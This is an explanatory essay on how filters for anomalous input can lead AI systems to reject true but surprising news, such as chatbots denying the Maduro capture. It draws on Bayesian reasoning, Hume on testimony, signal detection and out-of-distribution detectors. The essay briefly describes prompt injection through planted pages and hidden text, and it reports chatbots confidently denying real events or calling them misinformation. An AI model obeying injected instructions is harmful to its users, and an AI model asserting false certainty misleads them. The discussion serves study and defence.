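# When filtering anomalous inputs suppresses true but surprising information in AI systems

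## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Fortune (2026) reported that the United States struck Venezuela on 3 January 2026, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Hours after the raid, ChatGPT answered a question about it with "That didn't happen". Wired obtained the reply, and the Columbia Journalism Review discusses it in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

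The exchange is an example of a general problem. AI systems take in text, images and measurements from unvetted sources. Some of this material is false, some is faulty, and some comes from people who want the system to go wrong, so developers filter it. Many filters essentially measure how much an input differs from earlier inputs. Lies and true news often both differ a great deal, so a filter that measures only how unusual an input is can't distinguish them.

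The Maduro raid produced both real and fake pictures of an unprecedented event. Tuquero (2026), in *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, examined a picture of soldiers in fatigues escorting the captured president. A user of the social network X said he had made it with AI. Authentic photographs showed Maduro with agents who were not in fatigues. The fake and real pictures differed in their origin and in whether the uniforms matched other photographs, but a measure of unusualness does not account for either difference.

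### Two kinds of error

*False acceptance* means treating a false or hostile input as true. *False rejection* means treating a true or harmless input as false or hostile. Similar terms are standard in identity checks. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the *false accept rate (FAR)* as the proportion of wrongful identity claims that a system confirms, and the *false reject rate* as the proportion of truthful claims that it denies. A phone that unlocks for a stranger's finger has made a false acceptance. Greg Fiumara, who tests fingerprint software at NIST, describes a false rejection of his own in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*. After a transatlantic flight, one airport kiosk after another failed to match his face to his passport picture because light was reflecting off his shaved head. A kiosk in a corner, where he could block the glare, let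 him through.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A phone scores how similar a new fingerprint is to the stored one and unlocks when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it easier for the owner to get in, but also for strangers. The right setting depends on the consequences of each mistake. Fiumara points out that a false rejection on a phone means typing a password, whereas in a search of crime-scene prints a missed match may leave a criminal unfound and a wrong match may implicate an innocent person.

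News is harder to screen than fingerprints. A phone can check a finger against a stored template of its owner's fingerprint, which hardly changes, but no system has a template of future events. The nearest substitute is a record of past events, and an accurate report of a coup may match that record poorly.

One reason to screen inputs strictly is that almost anyone can publish a web page. A *planted document* is a page that someone has written or altered to make an AI system give a wrong answer or obey a hidden instruction. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers, as well as older tricks such as white text on a white background, which software can read but human visitors miss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that no browser agent (a model that operates a web browser on a user's behalf) is immune to hidden instructions, known as prompt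 injections. An agent that obeys one can take a harmful action as well as give a bad answer. Ordinary fakes also get through. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly replied that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. That claim is mild enough that a test for strangeness would probably have let it through.

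Rejecting true information also does harm, most of it where the information matters most. A report that a medicine's label has changed, or that a government has fallen, changes many more decisions than one that matches expectations. The wording of a denial can add to the harm. The AI search service Perplexity, for example, gave Wired a reply suggesting that claims of Maduro's capture "likely originate from misinformation". CJR argues that replies like this risk persuading users that somebody has manipulated them. A person who checks a true rumour with a chatbot and gets such an answer is worse off than one who never asked. Users can't easily protect themselves, because they can't see or control the signals that cause a question to be misrouted.

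### Prior, calibration and out-of-distribution input

A *prior* is the probability that someone gives a claim before new evidence arrives. Nobody asks for proof when a colleague phones to say that her train is late, but most people ask her to repeat herself if she says there is a cow on the platform. She is equally honest both times, but the second claim has a lower prior. That low prior is reasonable because cows on platforms are rare, but it would be a fault if it were so low that no phone call, photograph or newspaper could change it.

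*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. One dry day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated, because calibration describes a long run of forecasts. Saying flatly that something didn't happen expresses nearly 100 per cent confidence, so a system that does this is well calibrated only if it is right nearly every time.

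An *out-of-distribution* input is one unlike those that developers used to train a system. Similarly, a spell-checker draws a red line under a correctly spelt but uncommon surname because the name is not in its dictionary, which here stands in for the training data. Most people have learned not to read the line as "wrong". A simple spell-checker also misses "there" where the writer meant "their", because it only checks whether each word is in the dictionary.

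### From question to answer

A chatbot with web search uses what the model learned in training and what the system retrieves when a user asks a question. A surprising fact can be lost from either source.

Training consists largely of predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a model at first completes almost at random and later with "right", "around" or "back". After each attempt, the training process slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model. OpenAI says the finished model keeps these numbers but no copies of the text. *Model memory* is whatever the model can reproduce from these numbers. Facts can be lost before training starts, because OpenAI filters out spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that aggregate personal information, and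 this may also remove genuine pages that resemble spam. A truth that appears on three pages is also likely to be learned less well than a falsehood that appears on three thousand.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Later events are missing because data collection had stopped, not because a filter rejected them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff in June, so the model was about two months behind at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The gap grows for as long as a model stays in service, and Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027. The version of ChatGPT that denied the Maduro raid had a cutoff of September 2024. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that models may lack information about anything later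 than their cutoff.

When a system receives a question, it must decide whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent news, current prices, and people or organisations whose circumstances might have changed, and answers directly on topics such as mathematics and established facts. In Google's guide to Gemini, the model determines whether a search can improve the answer. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT "may" search automatically. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, describes this kind of internal assessment as an implicit retrieval policy. Searching every time would be slower and cost more; Anthropic charges developers $10 per thousand searches, plus the cost of processing the results. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also describes how a needless search can lead a model to attempt an answer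 when it would otherwise have correctly declined.

For surprising events, the decision to search is circular. It depends partly on the model's memory, which ends before the event, and only a search could supply what that memory lacks. For example, the question "Why did the minister resign?" contains a *presupposition*, or built-in assumption, that she resigned. If the model's memory still has her in office, the model may treat the question as an error to correct when it should treat it as a reason to search.

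If the search goes ahead, the system fetches documents for the model to read before it answers, a step called *retrieval*. The model or the software around it turns the question into one or more short queries, and a search engine ranks the pages that match. A query based on outdated assumptions may target the wrong thing. Google may demote or drop sites that break its spam policies. It also generally treats a new page as about as good as the rest of its site, which should favour a scoop in an established newspaper over the same scoop on a poor site. Developers who build on Claude can limit its searches to approved domains. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting, used by some organisations, that replaces the live web with OpenAI's stored copies of pages, which may not include this morning's news.

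In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes a short program that filters the results, and only what the program passes reaches the context window, the text from which the model composes its reply. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, over untrusted content in that window to flag likely prompt injections. The filter can drop a true report because it looks irrelevant, and a classifier can flag one because it looks like an attack. Sometimes the model reads only search snippets, the few lines of preview under each link, and never opens the page. The model then weighs the remaining information against model memory, which supports expected reports but does not support surprising ones and may contradict them.

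The last stage is the reply, which may include the fact but state it with the wrong degree of certainty. For example, it may call a confirmed event "alleged" or merge two conflicting reports into one confident sentence. Anthropic advises users to review the cited sources because the original pages may contain context that Claude's summary omits.

### Not receiving, rejecting and misreporting

A user sees the reply but little of what led to it, and different faults can produce similar replies. The model may never have received the information. It may have received it but rejected it, and answered from memory or some other source. Or it may have accepted the information but understated or overstated how well established it is.

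*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives an example that illustrates the difference. Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. In August, a search-equipped model was given the date and asked to check the claim that Alex Chriss held the post. It confirmed the claim and cited PayPal's own website. According to the log, the model ran one search and got eighteen results but opened no pages, so it had read no page that could have corrected it. If it had opened an article naming Lores as chief executive and still answered "Chriss", that would have been rejection. If it had answered that Lores "may have taken over, according to unconfirmed reports", it would have accepted the fact but misreported its standing.

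These faults need largely different remedies. Making a model trust documents more won't help if it never opened them, and a better search engine won't help if the model overrides what it reads. Telling the faults apart usually requires a log of the searches and the pages opened, but most users have at best a list of citations. Asking again helps a little, but replies vary partly by chance, so a single changed answer is weak evidence about the cause.

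In many reported "denials", the model never received the news. CJR reaches this conclusion about ChatGPT's reply on Maduro because ChatGPT searched and answered the same question correctly two days later, too soon for retraining to be a likely explanation. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, notes that Claude and Google did not get the same story wrong, which suggests that reports were available. This explanation is inferred from replies rather than a log, but it is reasonable. Perplexity's failure may have had a different cause. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the query got fewer computing resources and perhaps a stale answer. If so, the fraud screen acted on the question, and the news never reached the model.

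## How much a surprising report should change a belief

ChatGPT probably never read a report of the Maduro raid before denying it. A system that does read such a report still has to decide how much to believe it. That should depend on how probable the event seemed beforehand, how often the source reports such events when they happen, and how often it reports them when they don't. These numbers are usually guesses, but calculating with them shows which guesses affect the result most.

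### Bayes' rule with an unreliable source

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. *Odds* compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

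Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. A source would report it with probability 0.9 if it had happened and 0.001 if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900. One report raises the odds to 900 to 9,999, a probability of about 8 per cent.

Even if a source rarely makes things up, most of its reports of a rare event can be false. For example, if an event happens in 1,000 of ten million situations, the source might correctly report it 900 times. If it also falsely reports the event in about 9,999 of the other 9,999,000 situations, only about 900 of its 10,899 reports, or 8%, are true.

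If a second, independent source with the same error rates also reports the event, the odds are multiplied by 900 again, to about 81 to 1. An event that seemed almost certain not to have happened before the two reports now has a probability of about 99 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the false-report rate. People who invent stories tend to pick ones that others will want to repeat, so a source that is accurate about council meetings may be less accurate about coups. The table shows the effect of a false-report rate of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

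| Independent reports | False-report rate 0.001 | False-report rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 44.8% |
| 3 | more than 99.9% | 98.6% |

With the higher rate of false reports, two reports leave it unclear whether the event happened, and a third is enough to decide. The probability of reporting a real event matters much less. Halving it from 0.9 to 0.45 halves the likelihood ratio, whereas a tenfold rise in false reports cuts the ratio to a tenth.

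### Copies and silence

The multiplication works only for independent reports. If a second website automatically republishes whatever the first one prints, its report will follow the first whether or not the event happened. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even fifty such copies leave the probability at 8 per cent.

Even a modest chance of copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the second site repeats the first and a 90 per cent chance that it checks for itself. Given the first report, the second appears with probability 0.91 if the event happened and about 0.10 if it didn't. Its likelihood ratio falls from 900 to about 9, and the two reports together raise the probability of the event to 45 per cent instead of 99. Finding out whether two articles share an origin can therefore be more useful than finding a third article.

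Silence from other news outlets is also evidence against a report. If a major outlet would report a real event within a day with probability 0.9, its failure to do so has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. If two independent reports have raised the probability of an event to 99 per cent, a day of silence from three other major outlets lowers it to about 8 per cent. Silence in the first few minutes is weak evidence, because few outlets would have published yet even if the story were true. Silence in pages saved before the event is not evidence at all, so a system that searches only such pages and finds no mention of a coup should not lower its estimate.

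### Hume and the number of witnesses

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that people trust witnesses because experience shows that testimony usually matches the facts. When a witness reports something contrary to experience, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of the world, and Hume thought the testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported fact is. His maxim was that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle itself. He also thought false reports were common in such cases because people enjoy surprise and wonder, and enjoy passing them on. He gave the example of country towns, where neighbours spread rumours of marriage after two young people of equal standing had met only once or twice.

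Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume held that he "reasoned justly" because the accounts called for very strong testimony. The prince had seen a great deal of water, but only in a warm climate. In machine learning terms, a Russian winter was an out-of-distribution input. Hume made nearly the same point when he wrote that the inhabitants of Sumatra, never having seen water in Muscovy in winter, can't be positive about what would happen to it there.

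The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), thinks the prince who refused to believe travellers' reports of ice exposes a fault in Hume's theory. Earman reads Hume as holding that enough uniform experience makes a generalisation certain. The prince would then give ice a prior probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no number of travellers could have persuaded him. Earman points out that the prince had some relevant experience, such as vapour condensing and molten metal setting as they cool, which should have kept his probability of solid water above zero.

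Improbability alone is a poor reason to doubt a report. Richard Price, replying to Hume, observed that people rightly accept very improbable facts on slight testimony, and Earman works through Price's lottery example. Suppose a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that ticket 79 has won. If there are 1,000 tickets, her report raises the probability that 79 won from 1 in 1,000 to 90 per cent. With a million tickets it is still 90 per cent, because her mistakes are spread over all the wrong numbers and she would very rarely say "79" by mistake.

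The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a witness with an interest in the number 79. Suppose she has bet on it and announces "79" whenever she makes a false report. With 1,000 tickets, if she announces 79, the probability that it was drawn is now only 1 in 112. The number is as unlikely to be drawn as before, but she is now more likely to announce it falsely. Most of the unpredictable details in news reports, such as a final score or the name of a new minister, deserve belief because nobody had a reason to invent those particular details.

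In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles* (1838), Charles Babbage accepted Hume's maxim that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous, but argued that witnesses could meet this standard. He imagined two strangers who are each right 99 times in 100. In 10,000 pairs of statements, they agree on the truth 9,801 times, disagree 198 times, and agree on a falsehood once. Six such witnesses would all be wrong together once in a million million times. Babbage put the odds against a dead man's return to life, judged from past experience alone, at 200,000 million to 1, so the joint error of the six is five times as improbable as the miracle. Applying Bayes' rule to the same figures gives the miracle a probability of a little over 80 per cent.

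Earman shows that the witnesses need only be more likely to report the event when it happens than when it doesn't, even if they are wrong more often than right. Suppose each would report a real event with probability 0.9 and a non-existent one with probability 0.6. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 23 independent reports are enough to make an event with a prior of 1 in 10,000 more likely than not. If the two probabilities are equal, no number of reports changes the event's probability. If witnesses are more likely to report the event when it doesn't happen, each extra report makes it less probable.

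Earman does not believe in alien abductions, however, and says that hundreds of millions of witnesses would not change his mind. He doubts that the witnesses are independent. Many draw similar captors and describe similar examinations, and he attributes these similarities to media stories and television documentaries. Pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. His position is consistent with Babbage's arithmetic, which counts separate lines of evidence, because a million people who have watched the same programme may provide only one line of evidence.

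### Why strong evidence can raise belief in deception

More evidence can also strengthen the wrong explanation, or at least an unwelcome one. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes analyses a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards. By chance she should have been right one time in five, or about 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of about 77. The experimenters reported 9,410 correct guesses, almost 26 standard deviations above that. If chance and telepathy are the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy has more than a hundred nines after the decimal point, unless its prior probability is extremely small.

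Jaynes still didn't believe the telepathy claim, and he argues that Bayes' rule supports him. The calculation omits careless record-keeping, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and outright fraud, which he groups under "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. Deception could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, so the score rules out chance but leaves the odds between deception and telepathy where they were before the experiment.

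Jaynes set his prior for telepathy at about 1 in 10 billion. If the prior for deception is 1 in 1,000, then after the experiment deception is almost certain, and the probability of telepathy rises only to about 1 in 10 million. Another 37,000 trials from the same laboratory would not change that figure, because both explanations predict the results equally well.

The same kind of ceiling applies to news reports. Suppose again that an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single hoax has fooled every outlet. However many outlets report the event, its probability can't exceed about 9 per cent. If the chance of such a hoax is 1 in a million, the ceiling is 99 per cent. A system that tells a user a story probably comes from misinformation is making Jaynes's inference, which requires estimating both how common such hoaxes are and how rare the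 event is.

Evidence that deception would not produce can raise belief past the ceiling. Jaynes gives an example from his work with G. L. Bretthorst. They developed a way of estimating frequencies in signals, including those from nuclear magnetic resonance, that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thinks colleagues would have believed a claim of 50 per cent at once. They found it easier to believe that the two men were charlatans than that any method could be so good. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by giving away the software, so that doubters could try it on data they chose themselves. Likewise, educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore, until a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to examine.

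Jaynes argues that people can reason consistently and still disbelieve someone who is telling the truth. Even an ideal reasoner will therefore sometimes reject a true report on the evidence available at the time. But if a filter also rejects photographs, documents or measurements that a hoaxer could not easily have supplied, it has a fault that its designers can fix.

### Counting the same implausibility twice

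It is reasonable to trust a source less after it makes an implausible claim. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an unfamiliar website is careful, with a false-report rate of 0.001, and a 10 per cent chance that it is careless, with a rate of 0.1. Either kind would report a real event with probability 0.9. The average false-report rate is then about 0.011 and the likelihood ratio about 83. If the site reports an event with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the event to about 0.8 per cent. It also lowers the probability that the site is careful from 90 to about 9 per cent, because most reports of something so rare come from careless sites.

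It is a mistake to judge the same report again using the reduced trust of 9 per cent in the site. The average false-report rate would then seem to be about 0.09, which would lower the likelihood ratio to about 10 and the probability of the event to 0.1 per cent, even though no new evidence has arrived. This counts the event's low prior twice, once directly and once through the reduced trust in the site.

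The proper use of the reduced trust is to judge the site's next, unrelated claim. The reduction should also be reversible. In this example, careful and careless sites are equally likely to report a real event, so if the event turns out to have happened, the probability that the site is careful should go back to 90 per cent.

Under Hume's maxim, a reader weighs the testimony against the improbability of the event, then subtracts the weaker side from the stronger to decide how much assurance remains. Earman calls this "illicit double counting" because the weighing already accounts for the improbability. When two reports raise the probability of an event to 99 per cent, that figure already includes the prior of 1 in 10,000, so nothing should be subtracted from it.

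Software with several stages can make this mistake without anyone intending it, because each step looks sensible by itself. One stage might lower a site's score for carrying a strange claim. A later stage could then rank the claim lower because of that score, and the model that reads it could discount it again because it conflicts with the model's memory. Using a higher false-report rate for sensational claims is still legitimate, as long as the rate comes from evidence about how often people fabricate such claims and not from the implausibility of the particular claim.

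### Learning how far to trust a source

In practice, readers don't know a source's error rates, so they have to revise their trust in the source and their belief in its claims together. Bonzio (2020), in *Reliability*, identifies two main formal models of this process. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and makes reports that have no connection with the truth. Erik Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability, including a tendency to be wrong more often than right. In Olsson's model, a report from a sufficiently distrusted source can therefore lower belief in the claim it supports, whereas in Bovens and Hartmann's model a supporting report can at worst leave that belief unchanged.

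In the Bovens and Hartmann model, trust in a source can fall and then recover. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and four independent sources each have a 90 per cent chance of being reliable. An unreliable source would assert the event half the time. After the first source reports the event, its probability rises to about 0.2 per cent, and the probability that the source is reliable falls from 90 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. After all four sources report it, the event has a probability of 93 per cent, and the probability that the first source is reliable is back up to 88 per cent. A system that permanently blacklisted the first source after its report would have discarded the earliest warning of a real event.

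People behave somewhat like this. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch that supported the Bovens and Hartmann model, participants at first lowered their trust in a source that vouched for an unlikely hypothesis. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, study both how the source affects belief in the message and how the message affects opinion of the source.

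It is harder to say whether such revisions lead to accurate beliefs. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compared the two models in large-scale simulations. They found surprising similarities and important differences, and concluded that neither model settles how a person ought to treat testimony. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated agents that reason perfectly except that they may misjudge the quality of their evidence. They compared outcome-based updating, which adjusts trust once the truth is known, with expectation-based updating, which adjusts it immediately, based on how well a report fits the agent's existing beliefs. Misjudging quality made the agents' beliefs less accurate. The agents still reached accurate beliefs in some conditions, but no strategy helped in others.

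Expectation-based updating suits a system that must answer now, since the truth about today's news may take weeks to emerge. But an outlet that is often first with unexpected news will keep losing trust for reports that later prove correct, while one that repeats the common view gains trust easily. Outcome-based updating would reward the first outlet, but somebody has to go back and check the reports. Truth-discovery algorithms, which estimate the reliability of many sources and the truth of their claims together, have the same difficulty with true surprises.

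Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* shows that Bayesian reasoners can move further apart after receiving the same evidence, simply because they began with different opinions of the sources. This can happen even if their views on the claim don't affect how they read the evidence.

### When the prior and the evidence conflict

Suppose a system expects a quantity to be 0 and an instrument reports 10. The system needs one probability distribution for the true value and another for the instrument's error. How much the report should change the system's belief depends on the *tails* of both distributions, the probabilities they give to extreme values. In a normal distribution, the bell curve, a value more than ten standard deviations from the centre is almost impossible. A Cauchy distribution looks similar in the middle but has much heavier tails, with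 about 6 per cent of values more than ten units of scale from the centre.

If the prior and the error have the same scale, their tails decide where belief settles.

| Prior for the true value | Distribution of the error | Belief after observing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Centred on 5 |
| Normal | Cauchy | Centred near 0.2 |
| Cauchy | Normal | Centred near 9.8 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | Two peaks, near 0 and near 10 |

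When both distributions are normal, the updated belief settles halfway between the prior and the instrument's report, at a value that is unlikely according to both. Its standard deviation is about 0.7, the same as if the instrument had reported 0, so the uncertainty doesn't reflect the sharp conflict between the two sources.

When a prior belief and an observation conflict, the one with heavier tails has less influence, because heavier tails allow for the possibility that it is badly wrong. With a normal prior centred on 0 and Cauchy errors, which have heavy tails, an observation of 2 moves the most probable value to 1, but an observation of 10 moves it only to about 0.2. The more surprising the observation, the less effect it has. When both the prior and the errors have heavy tails, an observation of 10 produces two peaks, one near the prior and one near the observation. The average is 5,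 but 5 is only about a seventh as plausible as either peak. A system that reported the average would mislead its users. It would do better to say that one of the two sources is probably wrong and that it can't yet tell which.

A. P. Dawid published results of this kind in *Posterior expectations for large observations* (1973), and Anthony O'Hagan followed in 1979. Dawid and O'Hagan gave sufficient conditions for a calculation to reject either the data or the prior in favour of the other, as Andrade and O'Hagan explain in *Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions* (2006). The rejection becomes complete only as the conflict grows without limit. O'Hagan and Pericchi review the proofs in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012) and caution that they fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine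 use. The proofs therefore can't be read as a theory of how a language model treats a document.

Rejecting extreme observations follows from a choice about where to expect gross errors. For a water thermometer it is usually the right choice, because a broken thermometer is more likely than a lake warming by ten degrees overnight. It can be disastrous for earthquakes or financial crashes, where the quantity itself sometimes takes extreme values. A rule that discounts the largest readings most heavily will then fail when the readings matter most.

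### When to act on a report

A probability doesn't by itself say what to do. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true after the report, *A* the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the report has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, because it does harm only if the claim is false. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

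*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. To pass the threshold, Bayes' rule requires the combined likelihood ratio of the evidence to exceed *A*/*R* multiplied by the prior odds against the claim. For an event with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and equally harmful errors, that ratio must be above 9,999. Two independent reports with likelihood ratios of 900 each easily meet this requirement, with a combined ratio of 810,000, but two with ratios of 90 give only 8,100, which is not quite enough.

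The threshold for acting on a report changes greatly when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If false rejection is 20 times as harmful as false acceptance, a likelihood ratio of about 500 is enough, and one report with a ratio of 900 justifies action even though the event is still only 8 per cent probable. A hospital that reads one decent report of contamination in a batch of medicine should probably set the batch aside. If false acceptance is 20 times as harmful, the required ratio rises to about 200,000. The hospital could sensibly hold the batch without announcing that the medicine is contaminated, because the two actions have different consequences.

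A system can often check a surprising report before accepting or rejecting it. Suppose either error causes a loss of 100 units. If one report raises the probability of the event to 8 per cent, rejecting it has an expected loss of about 8 units, so a check that would settle the matter is worth up to about 8 units. Before the report, the same check was worth a hundredth of a unit. A single report can therefore justify a check even when it is too weak to justify belief. This assumes that *p* is well calibrated. A system that is right only 70 per cent of the time when it states 95 per cent will act too soon, even if it applies the correct formula.

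### Better discrimination or more doubt

If a developer changes a filter and it then lets through fewer false reports, the filter may have become better at distinguishing true reports from false ones, or it may just reject more of everything. Psychologists who study how people judge news face the same ambiguity. Pfänder and Altay (2025) illustrate it with two imaginary studies in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. Participants accept 50 per cent of true news and 20 per cent of false news in study A, and 80 per cent of true news and 50 per cent of false news in study B. The gap between the acceptance rates for true and false news is 30 percentage points in both studies.

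Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgments, separates *sensitivity*, the ability to tell two kinds of item apart, from *response bias*, the tendency to say yes or no. Under its usual bell-curve assumptions, studies A and B have the same sensitivity, about 0.84, and equal and opposite biases. The participants in study B could match study A's results just by becoming more suspicious. If a filter changed in the same way, a developer who tested it only on false items would see its error rate fall from 50 to 20 per cent and might conclude that it had improved, even though the share of true items it rejected had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

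Which of the two is preferable depends on how many of the items are true. In a stream of 1,000 items, half of them true, the error rates in studies A and B each produce 350 errors. If 950 items are true, the rates in study A produce 485 errors, 475 of them false rejections, while those in study B produce 215. If 950 are false, study A's rates produce 215 errors and study B's produce 485. Pfänder and Altay point out that people see much more true news than false, so wrongly doubting true news may harm the accuracy of their beliefs more than wrongly accepting false news, even when the two errors are equally large.

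Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis statistically pools 303 effects from 67 articles, in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true headlines and of false ones identified by fact-checkers. To measure discrimination, they took the difference between the average ratings of true and false news. The difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations, and participants rated true news as more accurate in 298 of the 303 effects. To measure bias, they compared how far the ratings of true news and of false news were from a perfect score. Ratings of true news were further off by 0.32 standard deviations, which means participants erred somewhat more by doubting true news than by believing false news.

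Participants distinguished true headlines from false ones about equally well whether or not the headlines suited their own political side. But their bias towards doubt was 0.78 standard deviations higher for unwelcome headlines, so they were more reluctant to believe these, whether true or false. An unwelcome headline is not the same as a surprising one, so this is only an analogy for filters, but it shows how a change in the threshold for belief can be mistaken for careful judgment.

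Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that media-literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games can reduce belief in true news as well as false news, and they urge researchers to test every intervention on both. The lean towards doubt may be partly due to the choice of test items, since fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are clearly false. Three American papers, with 10,170 participants, instead used headlines collected automatically as outlets published them. Their participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing too much.

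## Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier trained only on pictures of cats and dogs will still answer "cat" or "dog" when shown an aeroplane, perhaps with high confidence, because it has no other labels. An out-of-distribution detector is software that tries to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the answer. Most of the evidence about these detectors comes from photographs, so it applies to news and documents only by analogy.

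### From input to flag

The classifier first processes the input. A formula turns numbers from inside the classifier into a single score, and the software compares that score with a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering 40 detection methods, write the rule as follows:

flag input *x* if *S*(*x*) ≥ λ

Here *S* is a score that rises as inputs become less familiar, and λ is a threshold that depends on the application. The software may discard a flagged input, decline to answer, or pass the input to a person. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) recommends human review or some other fallback. Review delays a true input slightly but avoids losing it, as would happen if the software discarded it.

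Three common scores use different numbers from the classifier. A classifier with *K* labels computes *K* raw values called logits, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these:

MSP(*x*) = largest of exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

It measures how strongly the classifier prefers its first-choice label to the others. A low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

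The *energy* score measures the overall size of the logits, and a higher energy counts as less familiar:

*E*(*x*) = −log [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a maximum softmax probability of 99.95 per cent and an energy of about −10. Logits of 5, −3 and −4 give the same probability, because the gaps between the logits are the same, but an energy of about −5. The second input is therefore rated less familiar by its energy score but not by its softmax probability.

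The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the features of the input, a list of numbers *h*(*x*) that the network computes just before the logits:

*M*(*x*) = smallest over all labels *i* of (*h*(*x*) − μᵢ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average of the features for label *i* in the training data, and *C* is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score measures how far the input lies from the nearest group of training examples, relative to the usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to the score for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

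### How researchers grade detectors

The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) summarises the trade-off, over all thresholds, between catching unfamiliar inputs and flagging ordinary ones. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that AUROC equals the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher score than an ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

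Another common measure, the *false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate* (FPR@95), describes a single threshold, and its meaning depends on which inputs a paper calls positive. Zhang and colleagues call unfamiliar inputs positive, so an FPR@95 of 60 per cent means that a detector which catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs also wrongly flags 60 per cent of familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls familiar inputs positive, so the same figure means that a detector which accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs also wrongly accepts 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. AUROC avoids this confusion because swapping the labels and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

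A flag's usefulness in practice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how many of them are harmful, but neither measure reflects these factors.

### What a flag is worth

In a hypothetical example, a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 99,000 are ordinary, 900 are new but valid, and 100 are hostile. Its detector flags 5 per cent of the ordinary inputs and 80 per cent of each of the other two groups.

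| Kind of input | Number received | Number flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
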